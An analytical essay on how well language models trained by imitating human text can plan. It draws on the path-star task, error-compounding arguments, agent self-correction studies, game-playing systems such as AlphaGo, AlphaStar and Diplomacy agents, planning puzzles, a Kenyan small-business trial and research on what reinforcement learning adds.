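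Written plans leave out some skills because the people who have them can't put them into words. An experienced negotiator may sense that the other side is about to walk out, but write in her memoirs only that timing is everything. Less is lost when a text records what people did, though most strategic writing is more like a memoir than such a record. Strong chess players can't fully explain why a move looks right, but the move is in the game record, and a model can learn from it. A transcript of the negotiation would show when the negotiator made concessions, though not the facial expressions she was responding to.

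In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, an online dialogue with dxu, habryka points out that a writer may pause for a long time before a word, look something up or delete a paragraph, and none of this appears in the text. People have also learned habits that keep long reasoning on track, such as reminding themselves of the original problem. They mostly do this in their heads, so a model that imitates their writing won't learn to do it, even if it would help. Pretraining corrects the model's prediction of the next token, but it gives no feedback on how well a long chain of the model's own reasoning turned out.

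Dxu found this fairly persuasive but wasn't sure it meant models would be weak. If a model predicts text well despite seeing so little of the thinking behind it, its internal reasoning may be more powerful than its output suggests. Skills learned over short stretches may also work over longer ones. AlphaZero learned from searches that each examined 800 positions, but it plays better when it can examine many more. Habryka also guessed that a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to remind itself of the problem. If so, this gap limits base models much more than models that have had that further training.

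### Text as a shadow of thought

Yudkowsky, who argued that predicting text can require more intelligence than writing it, describes text as the shadow of its author's thoughts. Connor Blake, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that text contains enough information to reconstruct those thoughts. Blake compares it to a CT scan, which can reveal a tumour but can't show which gene mutated, because its resolution is too low.

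The comparison also suggests that a model could recover what one document leaves out by combining it with others. A CT scanner takes many flat X-ray images from different angles, and a computer combines them into a picture of the inside of the body. Similarly, a large corpus may contain the minutes of a meeting, a participant's letters, a rival's account and an auditor's report. Suppose a buyer never signs a contract with a supplier that depends on a single customer, but has never mentioned this rule to anyone. The rule would be easy to find from a thousand of her contracts and descriptions of the suppliers she turned down, though not from a single contract. The chess model that estimated players' skill from their moves alone made this kind of inference.

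This works only when different thoughts lead to different text somewhere in the corpus. If two ways of thinking have always produced the same words, a model can't tell which one the author used, and the two may lead to different plans in a new situation. The shadow objection is therefore strongest for facts like the phone call and weaker for habits of thought that affected many decisions. A model also doesn't have to recover an author's reasoning if it can reach an equally good plan another way.

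### Failures that nobody wrote up

Most failed plans leave fewer records than successful ones, although spectacular failures attract investigations. A founder whose company closed after a year, for example, has little reason to write a book about it. This imbalance in the training data can make a model better at imitating plans but worse at predicting their outcomes.

In the earlier example of a hundred commanders, seventy attacked and 20 per cent of them succeeded, while thirty withdrew and 60 per cent of them succeeded. Suppose historians record every success and every failed withdrawal, but only one in twenty failed attacks, because few of the attackers survived to describe them. The histories then contain 30 withdrawals and about 17 attacks. A model that imitates them withdraws 64 per cent of the time and succeeds 46 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent with complete records, because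 most of the failed attacks are missing.

But 83 per cent of the attacks in these histories succeed, so a model that learns from them will predict that attacking works better than withdrawing. If it writes five drafts and keeps the one with the best predicted outcome, it will nearly always attack, and it will succeed only 24 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent if it learns from complete records. Documents that record failures nobody described, such as casualty lists and bankruptcy registers, can reduce the error.

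### Following a path without finding its start

A model trained on complete, successful plans can still learn the wrong skill. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan show this with a puzzle called the path-star task. Several chains of numbered points lead away from a centre, like the arms of a star. The model gets a shuffled list of all the connections, along with the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. It has to write the path from the centre to the goal, such as 29, 12, 6, 59, 2.

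Only the first step is difficult, because several connections lead away from 29 but only one leads onward from 12. The easiest way to find the first step is to work backwards from the goal, from 2 to 59, then to 6 and 12. In training, however, the model receives the correct earlier steps before it predicts each new one, so it can predict 6 by looking up what follows 12, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

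Once the model has learned this shortcut, only its predictions of the first step can still improve. The first step is hard to learn because working backwards gives the right answer only if every part of the procedure is correct. For example, if the model could try ten operations at each of five stages, only one of the 100,000 combinations might lower the loss, and getting four stages right would not lower it at all.

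The researchers trained several models on up to 200,000 examples, until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new stars of the same size, the models chose the right arm about as often as they would by chance, which is one time in five for a star with five arms. GPT-2, which had already been pretrained on ordinary text, also failed. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, even if it was the wrong arm.

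Models trained to write the same paths backwards, from the goal to the centre, did far better, and even small ones learned the task. The backward path is the deliberation that the forward version leaves out. Many written plans also put a choice before the step that explains it. A company might buy land beside a railway, build a factory and then ship its products by rail. It chose the land because it intended to ship by rail, but the shipping comes last in the plan. A model can learn to predict "ship by rail" from "beside a railway" without learning to choose a site with shipping in mind.

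Choosing among several attempts would solve the puzzle itself. With a program that checks whether a path ends at the goal, a star with five arms would take five attempts on average. But a plan with ten such choices in a row, each with five options, would take nearly ten million.

### Remedies for the path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the earlier steps during training, which removes the shortcut. This worked on some of the easier stars, but in most cases the models couldn't even fit the training data.

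Other researchers have trained models to look further ahead. According to *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), models that learn to predict two tokens at a time start to reason backwards from the goal. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model that learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens perfectly solved a star with five arms of five points, while models that learned to predict the exact tokens did not. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several such methods made ordinary next-token prediction significantly worse. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) instead uses a model that doesn't have to write from left to right.

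In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Frydenlund argues that such changes aren't necessary. Frydenlund's earlier paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), had shown that a standard language model can represent a solution, but left open whether it can learn one. In the new experiments, standard training failed even on stars with nine points, but several small changes to the examples made the task learnable. These included naming a random point on the arm as the goal, instead of always the last, and mixing arms of different lengths. Frydenlund's explanation is that these changes give the model easier versions of the same problem, so it can learn to find a goal two steps away before it has to find one four steps away.

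Ordinary text contains short plans as well as long ones, so it may already provide this kind of practice. Frydenlund expects the problem to be much weaker in complex tasks, if it occurs at all. But none of the remedies kept working as the stars grew, and changing the goal succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions like those of the original experiments. Frydenlund also doubts that the puzzle tests planning, because some models identified an arm but still couldn't trace it. The experiments show that next-token prediction can fail to teach a model how to choose a first step, but not how often this happens with real plans. Bachmann and Nagarajan only conjecture that this failure also spoils stories.

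### How errors multiply

If a model gets each step of a plan right 99 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance is about 90 per cent. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) gives the number of steps at which the chance falls to 50 per cent as roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. That is about 70 steps at an error rate of 1 per cent and 700 at 0.1 per cent.

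This arithmetic applies to people too, but imitators have an additional problem. In behaviour cloning, the learner copies a demonstrator's next action in each situation. Someone who learns to drive from recordings of an excellent driver may never see a car that has left the road, and so won't know how to get back. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), this is the reason why errors can grow faster than the length of a task. If the learner errs with probability ε at each familiar step, and in the worst case loses one point at every step from its first error onwards, its expected loss over H steps is at most about

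$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon\,(H-t+1)=\epsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

With ε at 0.1 per cent, the loss is 5 points out of 100 for a task of 100 steps and 500 out of 1,000 for a task of 1,000 steps, so a task ten times as long loses a hundred times as many points. A learner that always recovered after one step would lose only about 0.1 points on the shorter task and 1 point on the longer one.

Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to train the learner over several rounds in which it gradually takes over from the expert, so that it learns from the situations its own actions lead to. For a language model, this would mean having strategists continue or correct its half-finished plans. Pretraining text contains very few examples of this.

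Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the loss can grow much more slowly. They consider the chance that the learner departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a complete run, instead of its average error per step. They also assume that it trains with the logarithmic loss, which is the same cross-entropy loss that language models use. With n complete demonstrations, they get

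$$\text{shortfall}\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of strategies the learner can represent, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The number of steps doesn't appear. If a task gives a single reward at the end, a longer version needs no more demonstrations. If every step earns a reward, R grows with the length, and the number of demonstrations has to grow in proportion.

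The result assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation and that the learner can represent that behaviour exactly. Avoiding the quadratic growth also requires the learner to use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. The table gives the factor by which the number of demonstrations must grow, in the worst case, to keep the shortfall the same when a task becomes ten times as long.

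| Demonstrator and learner | One reward for the whole task | A reward at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent demonstrator, shared parameters | 1 | 10 |
| Consistent demonstrator, separate parameters for each step | 10 | 100 |
| Demonstrator who varies, shared parameters | 1 | 100 |

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that longer tasks didn't increase the shortfall. The results of their language experiments were mostly similar, though less clear.

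Human planners facing the same situation often choose differently, so the last row best matches a language model's situation. Errors can still grow more slowly in that case if no single unusual choice does much harm. None of these bounds shows how to exceed human level, since they measure only how far the imitator falls short of its demonstrator.

### LeCun's drift argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that errors compound with every token a model writes. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Better training lowers e, but with any value above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong. LeCun was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

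The reason to expect errors to persist is similar to Ross and Bagnell's. A model is trained on human text, but when it writes, each new word depends partly on what it has already written. Suppose it is annotating a chess game and writes that White has lost the queen when the queen is still on the board. Chess books rarely contain that mistake, so the model's training data has few examples of what should follow it. The model may continue as if the queen were gone, which makes the commentary even less like the books.

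Small differences from human writing add up. If a model is, on average, 1.01 times as likely as a person to produce each token, it is over 400 million times as likely to produce the whole text after 2,000 tokens. A perfect detector would be almost certain that no human wrote it. But the text can still be a good plan, because the same plan can be worded in many ways.

LeCun's formula also depends on strong assumptions. LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that it assumes errors are independent, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Miranda adds that it assumes the error rate is constant and the model never corrects its errors. The last assumption matters most. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model reasoning in writing can give a wrong answer and then correct it. Its chance of being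 wrong therefore rises and then falls.

If a model goes wrong with probability e at each step and gets back on track with probability r, over a long task it is on track r/(r + e) of the time. If e is 1 per cent and r is 20 per cent, this is 95 per cent, however long the task is. LeCun's formula is the special case in which r is zero. Miranda proposes testing which of the two descriptions fits systems that have a reliable checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

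Some planning errors can't be corrected. For example, a company can't take back a contract it has signed. If one error in ten is permanent and the model repairs the rest, a 100-step plan with a 1 per cent error rate per step succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent if it repairs none. A model also has to notice its errors, and polished text contains few examples of this because writers usually remove their mistakes before publication. Discussion threads and software revision histories contain more.

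### How often models correct themselves

Recent measurements support parts of both positions. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models received the plan and all the knowledge they needed, and only had to carry it out. Their accuracy per step fell as the tasks got longer. They also made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in the text, much as the drift argument predicts. Reasoning in writing before answering reduced this effect. Larger models had the same problem, but could still carry out many more steps than smaller ones.

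Models are often poor at finding their own errors without outside help. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5 answered 66 per cent of questions correctly and fixed 26.8 per cent of its errors. The strongest model answered 94 per cent correctly but fixed only 16.7 per cent of its errors. It was not necessarily worse at correction, since the few questions it got wrong were probably harder.

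Agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, can see the results of their actions. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered without help from 33 per cent of their errors on web tasks (66 of 201). On tasks in ordinary desktop software, the rate was 46 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66 per cent for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest recovery took 78 steps. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, made errors in 79 per cent of its runs on one set of tasks and 96 per cent on another, and recovered from only 19 per cent of its faulty steps.

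*SecondChance* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a complete recovery requires more than correcting the original error. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16 per cent of its runs, or 27 per cent when it had a plan for the repair. Overall success rates can hide this weakness. In one test environment, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place.

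The recovery rate makes a large difference to long plans. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, a planner that repairs none of its errors gets through 100 steps with no error left uncorrected 37 per cent of the time. Repairing 19 per cent of errors raises that only to 44 per cent, while repairing 66 per cent raises it to 71 per cent. These agents all had further training after pretraining, some of which may have rewarded them for recovering from mistakes, so their recovery rates may be higher than imitation alone would produce.

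## How imitation-trained planners compare with people

Games allow the clearest comparison between imitators and people. A game has a definite result, thousands of players have ratings, and researchers can test the same system before and after it trains on results. In Go, StarCraft II and Diplomacy, researchers first trained a neural network to predict human moves, then tried to improve it with reinforcement learning, search (looking ahead and choosing the move with the best predicted result) or both. These networks were not language models, but their training began the same way, with moves in place of words.

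### Go and StarCraft

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the training of AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go. The researchers trained a network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from games on an online server. In new positions, it predicted the human move correctly 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier network. They then copied the network and trained the copy by reinforcement learning. It played against earlier versions of itself and received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original.

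On the paper's rating scale, a player who wins 79 per cent of games is about one amateur rank stronger than the opponent, so reinforcement learning improved a network that played without looking ahead by roughly one rank. Search seems to have added more. Without search, the reinforcement-trained network won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a program of good amateur strength. With search, the complete AlphaGo won 99 per cent against Pachi even after giving it four free moves, and it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none.

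AlphaGo played better when its search used moves suggested by the imitation network rather than by the stronger, reinforcement-trained one. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Similarly, base language models seem better suited to writing varied drafts than the tuned models made from them.

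Human games were less useful for learning to judge positions. When the researchers trained a network to predict the winner from positions in complete human games, it memorised the results, with an average squared error of 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. This happened because neighbouring positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. The problem almost disappeared when the researchers used 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself. The errors were then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. A company's history similarly contains hundreds of decisions and perhaps one bankruptcy, but researchers can't generate millions more company histories to train on.

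StarCraft II is closer to what people usually mean by strategy. Players build an economy and command hundreds of units in real time while seeing only part of the map, choosing from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's AlphaStar, which first learned to predict the actions in recorded human games. It then had 44 days of reinforcement learning in a league of agents that kept adapting to one another. At three points in its training, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's official ranking system.

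| Version of AlphaStar | Rating | Position among ranked human players |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3,699 | Above 84 per cent |
| After 27 days of reinforcement learning | Not given here | Within the top 0.5 per cent |
| After 44 days of reinforcement learning | 5,835 to 6,275, depending on the side it played | Above 99.8 per cent |

Imitation alone produced a player well above the median but far from the best. Its ranking doesn't show whether it had surpassed the people it learned from, because the players in its training games may not have been typical of all ranked players.

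Reinforcement learning also did badly without imitation. In a smaller experiment on one map, the researchers rated several versions on a scale where a program that never acts scores zero. Reinforcement learning with no human data reached 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" opponent. Imitation alone reached 936, and reinforcement learning that started from the imitation network reached 1,020. Penalising departures from human behaviour raised that to 1,400, and also having the agents practise strategies sampled from human games raised it to 1,540.

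Vinyals and colleagues explain why an agent learning by trial and error needs examples from human games. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Its reward falls, so it learns to avoid aircraft before it can discover their value. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of suitable steps that a good air strategy requires, but human games contain many examples of such strategies.

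### Diplomacy with and without search

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. Players must cooperate to get far, although only one can win outright. Researchers have mostly studied a version in which players can't exchange messages and can show their intentions only through their moves.

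Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, built an agent called SearchBot without any reinforcement learning. They trained an imitation network on 46,148 online games, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings. The network also learned to estimate the final scores from a position. On each turn, SearchBot works as follows:

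1. The imitation network lists the most likely sets of orders for each player, usually five for every unit the player controls.
2. The program tries combinations of these orders. For each combination, it assumes that everyone will then play as the imitation network predicts for two or three more rounds of movement, and it estimates the final scores from the resulting position.
3. It repeats this at least 256 times, and each time shifts every player towards the orders that would have scored better against the others' choices.
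4. SearchBot submits its own orders from the result, and starts again on the next turn.

An average player scores one seventh of the points, or 14.3 per cent. In games with one SearchBot and six copies of the imitation network, SearchBot scored 52.7 per cent. A single copy of the imitation network scored 0.9 per cent against six SearchBots. These results somewhat overstate SearchBot's strength, because it plans on the assumption that its opponents act like the imitation network, and here they did. But it also did well against people, scoring 26.6 per cent over 116 anonymous games on a popular website and ranking 17th out of 901 players.

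The top two finishers at the 2017 world championship also looked for weaknesses by playing alone against six copies of a program. They scored an average of 22.5 per cent over 35 games against the imitation network and 5.7 per cent over 35 games against SearchBot. The samples were small, but even these players were losing to SearchBot on average after repeated practice against it.

SearchBot is good evidence that a model trained to imitate people can play well above their average level if it chooses moves by their predicted outcomes. It drew its candidate moves, its predictions of other players' moves and its estimates of the final score from human games. An earlier group had used reinforcement learning to train a Diplomacy imitator further, and the result scored 18.9 per cent against six copies of the original imitator. Against the same opponents, a better imitation network scored 20.2 per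 cent and SearchBot scored 51.1 per cent.

However, SearchBot had the exact rules of its game, so it could calculate the next position from any set of orders it assumed. Only people's later choices were uncertain. By contrast, a firm that cuts its prices has to guess how both its rivals and its customers will react. Even with exact rules, SearchBot did not improve by looking more than three or four rounds ahead.

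*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, an agent that added reinforcement learning to imitation. Diplodocus practised against itself, with a penalty for moving too far from human play. In a contest among programs, two versions of it scored 28 and 29 per cent, while an updated agent that combined search with imitation alone scored 14 per cent.

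Two versions of Diplodocus also played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. The table shows some of the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Player | Rank | Average score (%) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, version closer to human play | 1 | 27 | 50 |
| Best human | 2 | 25 | 13 |
| Diplodocus, version freer to depart from it | 3 | 26 | 50 |
| DORA, trained only by playing itself | 32 | 13 | 50 |

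Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. DORA's result is more striking because the same method, without human data, had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, players depend on one another's habits and expectations, which an agent trained only against copies of itself hasn't learned. Most business and political plans also depend on other people's cooperation, so knowledge of how people behave may remain valuable to a planner however much it learns from results.

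In chess, Go and Diplomacy, imitation networks tend to play worse than the people they imitate, according to the same paper. The chess models that outplayed every amateur in their training data are an exception, but they did so only at low temperature and only when they had learned from weak players, whose errors were apparently scattered enough to cancel out.

### Planning puzzles

Language models at first did badly at puzzles that most people can solve. In Blocksworld, the planner rearranges blocks into given stacks, moving one block at a time. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports a test in which 50 people each tried one such puzzle, chosen at random from the 500 used to test language models. The people did better than the language models of the time. Thirty-nine of them, or 78 per cent, wrote a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible.

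A second paper with the same main title, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), also tested whether a language model could help people with the puzzle. Ten of 49 people failed without the model's help, and 15 of 48 failed with it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results give no sign that the model helped. Nearly all the failed plans in both groups contained a step that broke the rules.

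These results are out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested newer models on 360 new puzzles of eight kinds, including Blocksworld, the box-pushing game Sokoban and deliveries by truck. The set includes puzzles with up to 477 blocks, and some plans need more than 1,000 steps. In PlanBench, the usual test for language models, Blocksworld puzzles have at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan.

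The researchers also made a version with random strings in place of all the meaningful names, so that the models could not get hints from words like "truck" or "drive". The table compares the models with Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

| System | Puzzles solved with ordinary names | Puzzles solved with random names |
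|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other puzzles even with random names, so memory of similar problems may have helped it solve them. It never recognised the other four kinds of puzzle, but across those four it solved only seven fewer problems with random names than with the original ones.

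Several of the plans ran to more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps. If each step had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error and no errors were corrected, a plan of that length would succeed only 18 per cent of the time. The models must therefore make very few errors on such tasks or catch the ones they make, so the argument that errors inevitably ruin long outputs doesn't hold for them at these lengths.

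This experiment compared models with conventional planning programs, not with people. Those programs have long been able to solve puzzles too big for anyone to do by hand, typically in seconds on one processor core. In Blocksworld, Gemini usually put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom, a simple strategy that a patient person could carry out in an afternoon with a pencil. On such puzzles, the models probably outdo people more by staying accurate through long plans than by finding clever strategies. The test accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional programs are still clearly better at finding the shortest one.

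A puzzle also lists every possible action and its exact effect. How well a model solves puzzles is therefore weak evidence of whether it can work out which actions a struggling shop could take, or what they would lead to.

### Advice for small businesses in Kenya

Few studies have followed real plans through to their results. The researchers behind one such study, in Kenya, describe it in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). They recruited 640 small-business owners in food and drink, agriculture, car washing and other trades. Between May and November 2023, a randomly chosen half could ask an adviser based on GPT-4 for help over WhatsApp, and the researchers measured how the businesses did. Eighty per cent of the participants had never used this kind of AI tool.

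The published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear average effect on revenues and profits. But the working paper by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found that businesses that had already been doing well gained just over 15 per cent from the adviser, while those that had been doing badly lost about 8 per cent. If the groups were equal in size, the average gain would be about 3.5 per cent, which is small enough to be hard to distinguish from zero.

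The researchers traced the difference to which suggestions the owners chose and how they carried them out. Owners of strong and weak businesses had asked similar questions and received similar advice, so judges who read only the advice would have given both groups' conversations similar marks.

One would expect this if the model is good at producing options and the user has to choose among them. An adviser that suggests a discount, a loan and a new menu helps an owner who knows that only the menu suits her customers, but it may harm one who takes the loan. The adviser might have done better by also predicting how each suggestion would turn out for that particular business, but it would have needed facts that many owners may not have thought to type.

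The trial compared owners who had the adviser with owners who did not, so it can't show whether GPT-4 gives better or worse advice than a human consultant. It does show that in 2023, advice from a model with wide general knowledge did not improve results for everyone who received it. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might produce a different result.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

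*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) compared AI and human planners directly by having 43 expert researchers each carry out a randomly assigned research idea, written by either a person or a language model. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. In an earlier blind comparison, experts had rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. The table shows how the average scores changed between the written idea and the finished project, as summarised in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

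| What reviewers scored | Change for AI ideas | Change for experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas averaged 6.00 points for expected effectiveness, compared with 4.83 for the experts' ideas. Afterward, the AI ideas averaged 4.13 and the experts' ideas 4.78. This final difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't prove that the experts' ideas were better. But the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the experts' on all four measures, which shows that their initial lead was misleading.

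The reviewers explained part of the drop. They often had to speculate about whether a proposal would work, but with a finished project they had the results and applied a stricter standard. However, they read the experts' ideas under the same two conditions, and those scores hardly fell on three of the four measures, so the AI ideas must have had weaknesses that were hard to see in the proposals.

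The way the AI ideas were selected may have made this worse. The system drafted 4,000 short ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and had a model rank the rest in a tournament. Because the rankings were imperfect and there were so many candidates, the winners were likely to be ideas that looked better than they were. If the reviewers' scores depended on the same surface qualities as the model's rankings, the winners would score well as proposals and then do worse when carried out. The experts' ideas had not been picked from thousands of drafts, so there was less reason to expect them to do worse.

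If this explanation is correct, improving how models judge ideas would help more than improving how they write them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists two proposals from the study: training models to predict how an idea will turn out, and feeding the results of finished experiments back into the next round of ideas, which goes beyond imitation. Wen and colleagues trained a system to make such predictions using the outcomes of earlier AI research.

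Even the final scores in this study were reviewers' opinions. Reviewers who see an experiment's results know much more than those who see only the proposal, but they still don't know whether anyone will use the method five years later. Evaluating a business strategy after only one quarter would have the same weakness.

### The problem of attribution

The commercial models in these field studies and puzzles had further training after pretraining, so their successes don't show what imitation alone can do. Their failures are just as hard to interpret, because preference tuning rewards answers that people like to read and may have made GPT-4's business advice more agreeable without making it more effective.

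The planning puzzle results hint at what caused the improvement. GPT-4.1, which doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers, solved 20 puzzles with ordinary names and none with random ones. Every model that did much better writes such reasoning, which developers improve with reinforcement learning. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large improvement is probably due to its specific training on reasoning. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 may differ in many other ways, including size and pretraining text, and the experiment included no base models.

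AlphaGo and AlphaStar don't have this problem, because their makers measured the same network before and after reinforcement learning. An equivalent test for language models would compare a base model with its further-trained version on the same tasks, giving each model many attempts. Researchers have run such tests in mathematics and programming but disagree about what the results mean.

### What reinforcement learning adds

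Yue and colleagues made the best-known case that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model gained in pretraining. Their main evidence is that base models overtake the versions trained with reinforcement learning when both get many attempts at each problem. Three further results support their interpretation.

One base model could solve almost all the problems from a mathematics competition that its trained version could solve. During training, the share of practice problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The base model also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's answers, similar to those of the answers it was most likely to write itself, but this check used only two problems, so it adds little evidence.

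With 256 attempts, a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school-level mathematics questions. The base model had produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because an answer has to pass a series of tests.

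Repeated sampling also shows that a model can solve many more problems than its single answers suggest. The researchers tried six versions of reinforcement learning. With each, the share of problems that the trained model solved in one attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the share that the base model solved within 256. A user with a reliable way to check answers could get much of this benefit without further training, but no such check exists for a business plan.

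Distillation, in which a model learns to predict the written reasoning of a stronger model, did extend what the models could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model, however many attempts each was given. Distillation is still imitation, since it uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining. The result suggests that the base model's limit came partly from its training text, which seldom shows how people think before they write, and that next-token prediction can teach more when the text includes the reasoning. But DeepSeek-R1 had learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that human text could have done the same.

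Several later papers dispute the general conclusion. Cai and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model if the training follows a curriculum. In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, a model trained with reinforcement learning often chose correct moves that the base model had almost never chosen. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change their result. When they increased the attempts per practice problem from 8 to 32, the trained model improved slightly, but the base model still overtook it. They suggest that the training explores too little of the enormous space of possible texts, and that models may need to act over many turns and observe the results.

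The main reason to doubt that reinforcement learning can go far beyond pretraining is that it can only reward what the model already does occasionally. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and makes eight attempts per round, fewer than one round in a hundred contains anything to reward. In practice, the model can't learn from a plan it would write only once in a billion attempts. AlphaStar's failure without human games is an example.

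Developers can partly avoid the difficulty by starting with easy problems, so that the model can use each new skill to solve slightly harder ones. Sceptics expect this to stop working eventually, because they believe such training draws out existing skills and can't lead to a way of thinking that the model never tries. Optimists answer that repeated sampling keeps finding correct reasoning in surprisingly weak models, so the training has much more to build on than the models' ordinary answers suggest.

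The length of the plan may matter more than either side's general position. Suppose a plan succeeds only if every decision in it is right, and a base model gets each decision right half the time. Reinforcement learning then raises that rate to 90 per cent on four fifths of problems but makes the model unable to solve the rest. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solves.

| Decisions in the plan | Base model, 1 attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | Trained model, 1 attempt | Trained model, 256 attempts |
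|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5 | 100 | 58 | 80 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 22 | 28 | 80 |
| 30 | About 0 | About 0 | 3 | 80 |

With three decisions, the results look like those of Yue and colleagues. The trained model does better with one attempt, but with more attempts the base model overtakes it and solves every problem. With thirty decisions, the base model would need about a billion attempts to produce a successful plan, while the trained model would need about 24 on the problems it can solve. Yet each choice the trained model makes is one the base model would have made half the time.

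The same is true of AlphaGo. The imitation network might often have played each move that the reinforcement-trained network chose, but a player makes about 75 moves in a typical game. If the imitation network chose each move half the time, it would play the whole sequence about once in 4 × 10²² games. Mathematics problems with short solutions are therefore a poor guide to what reinforcement learning adds to long plans. A better test would be to give the eight kinds of planning puzzle to a base model and its reinforcement-trained version, with several hundred attempts each, and compare their results as the plans get longer.
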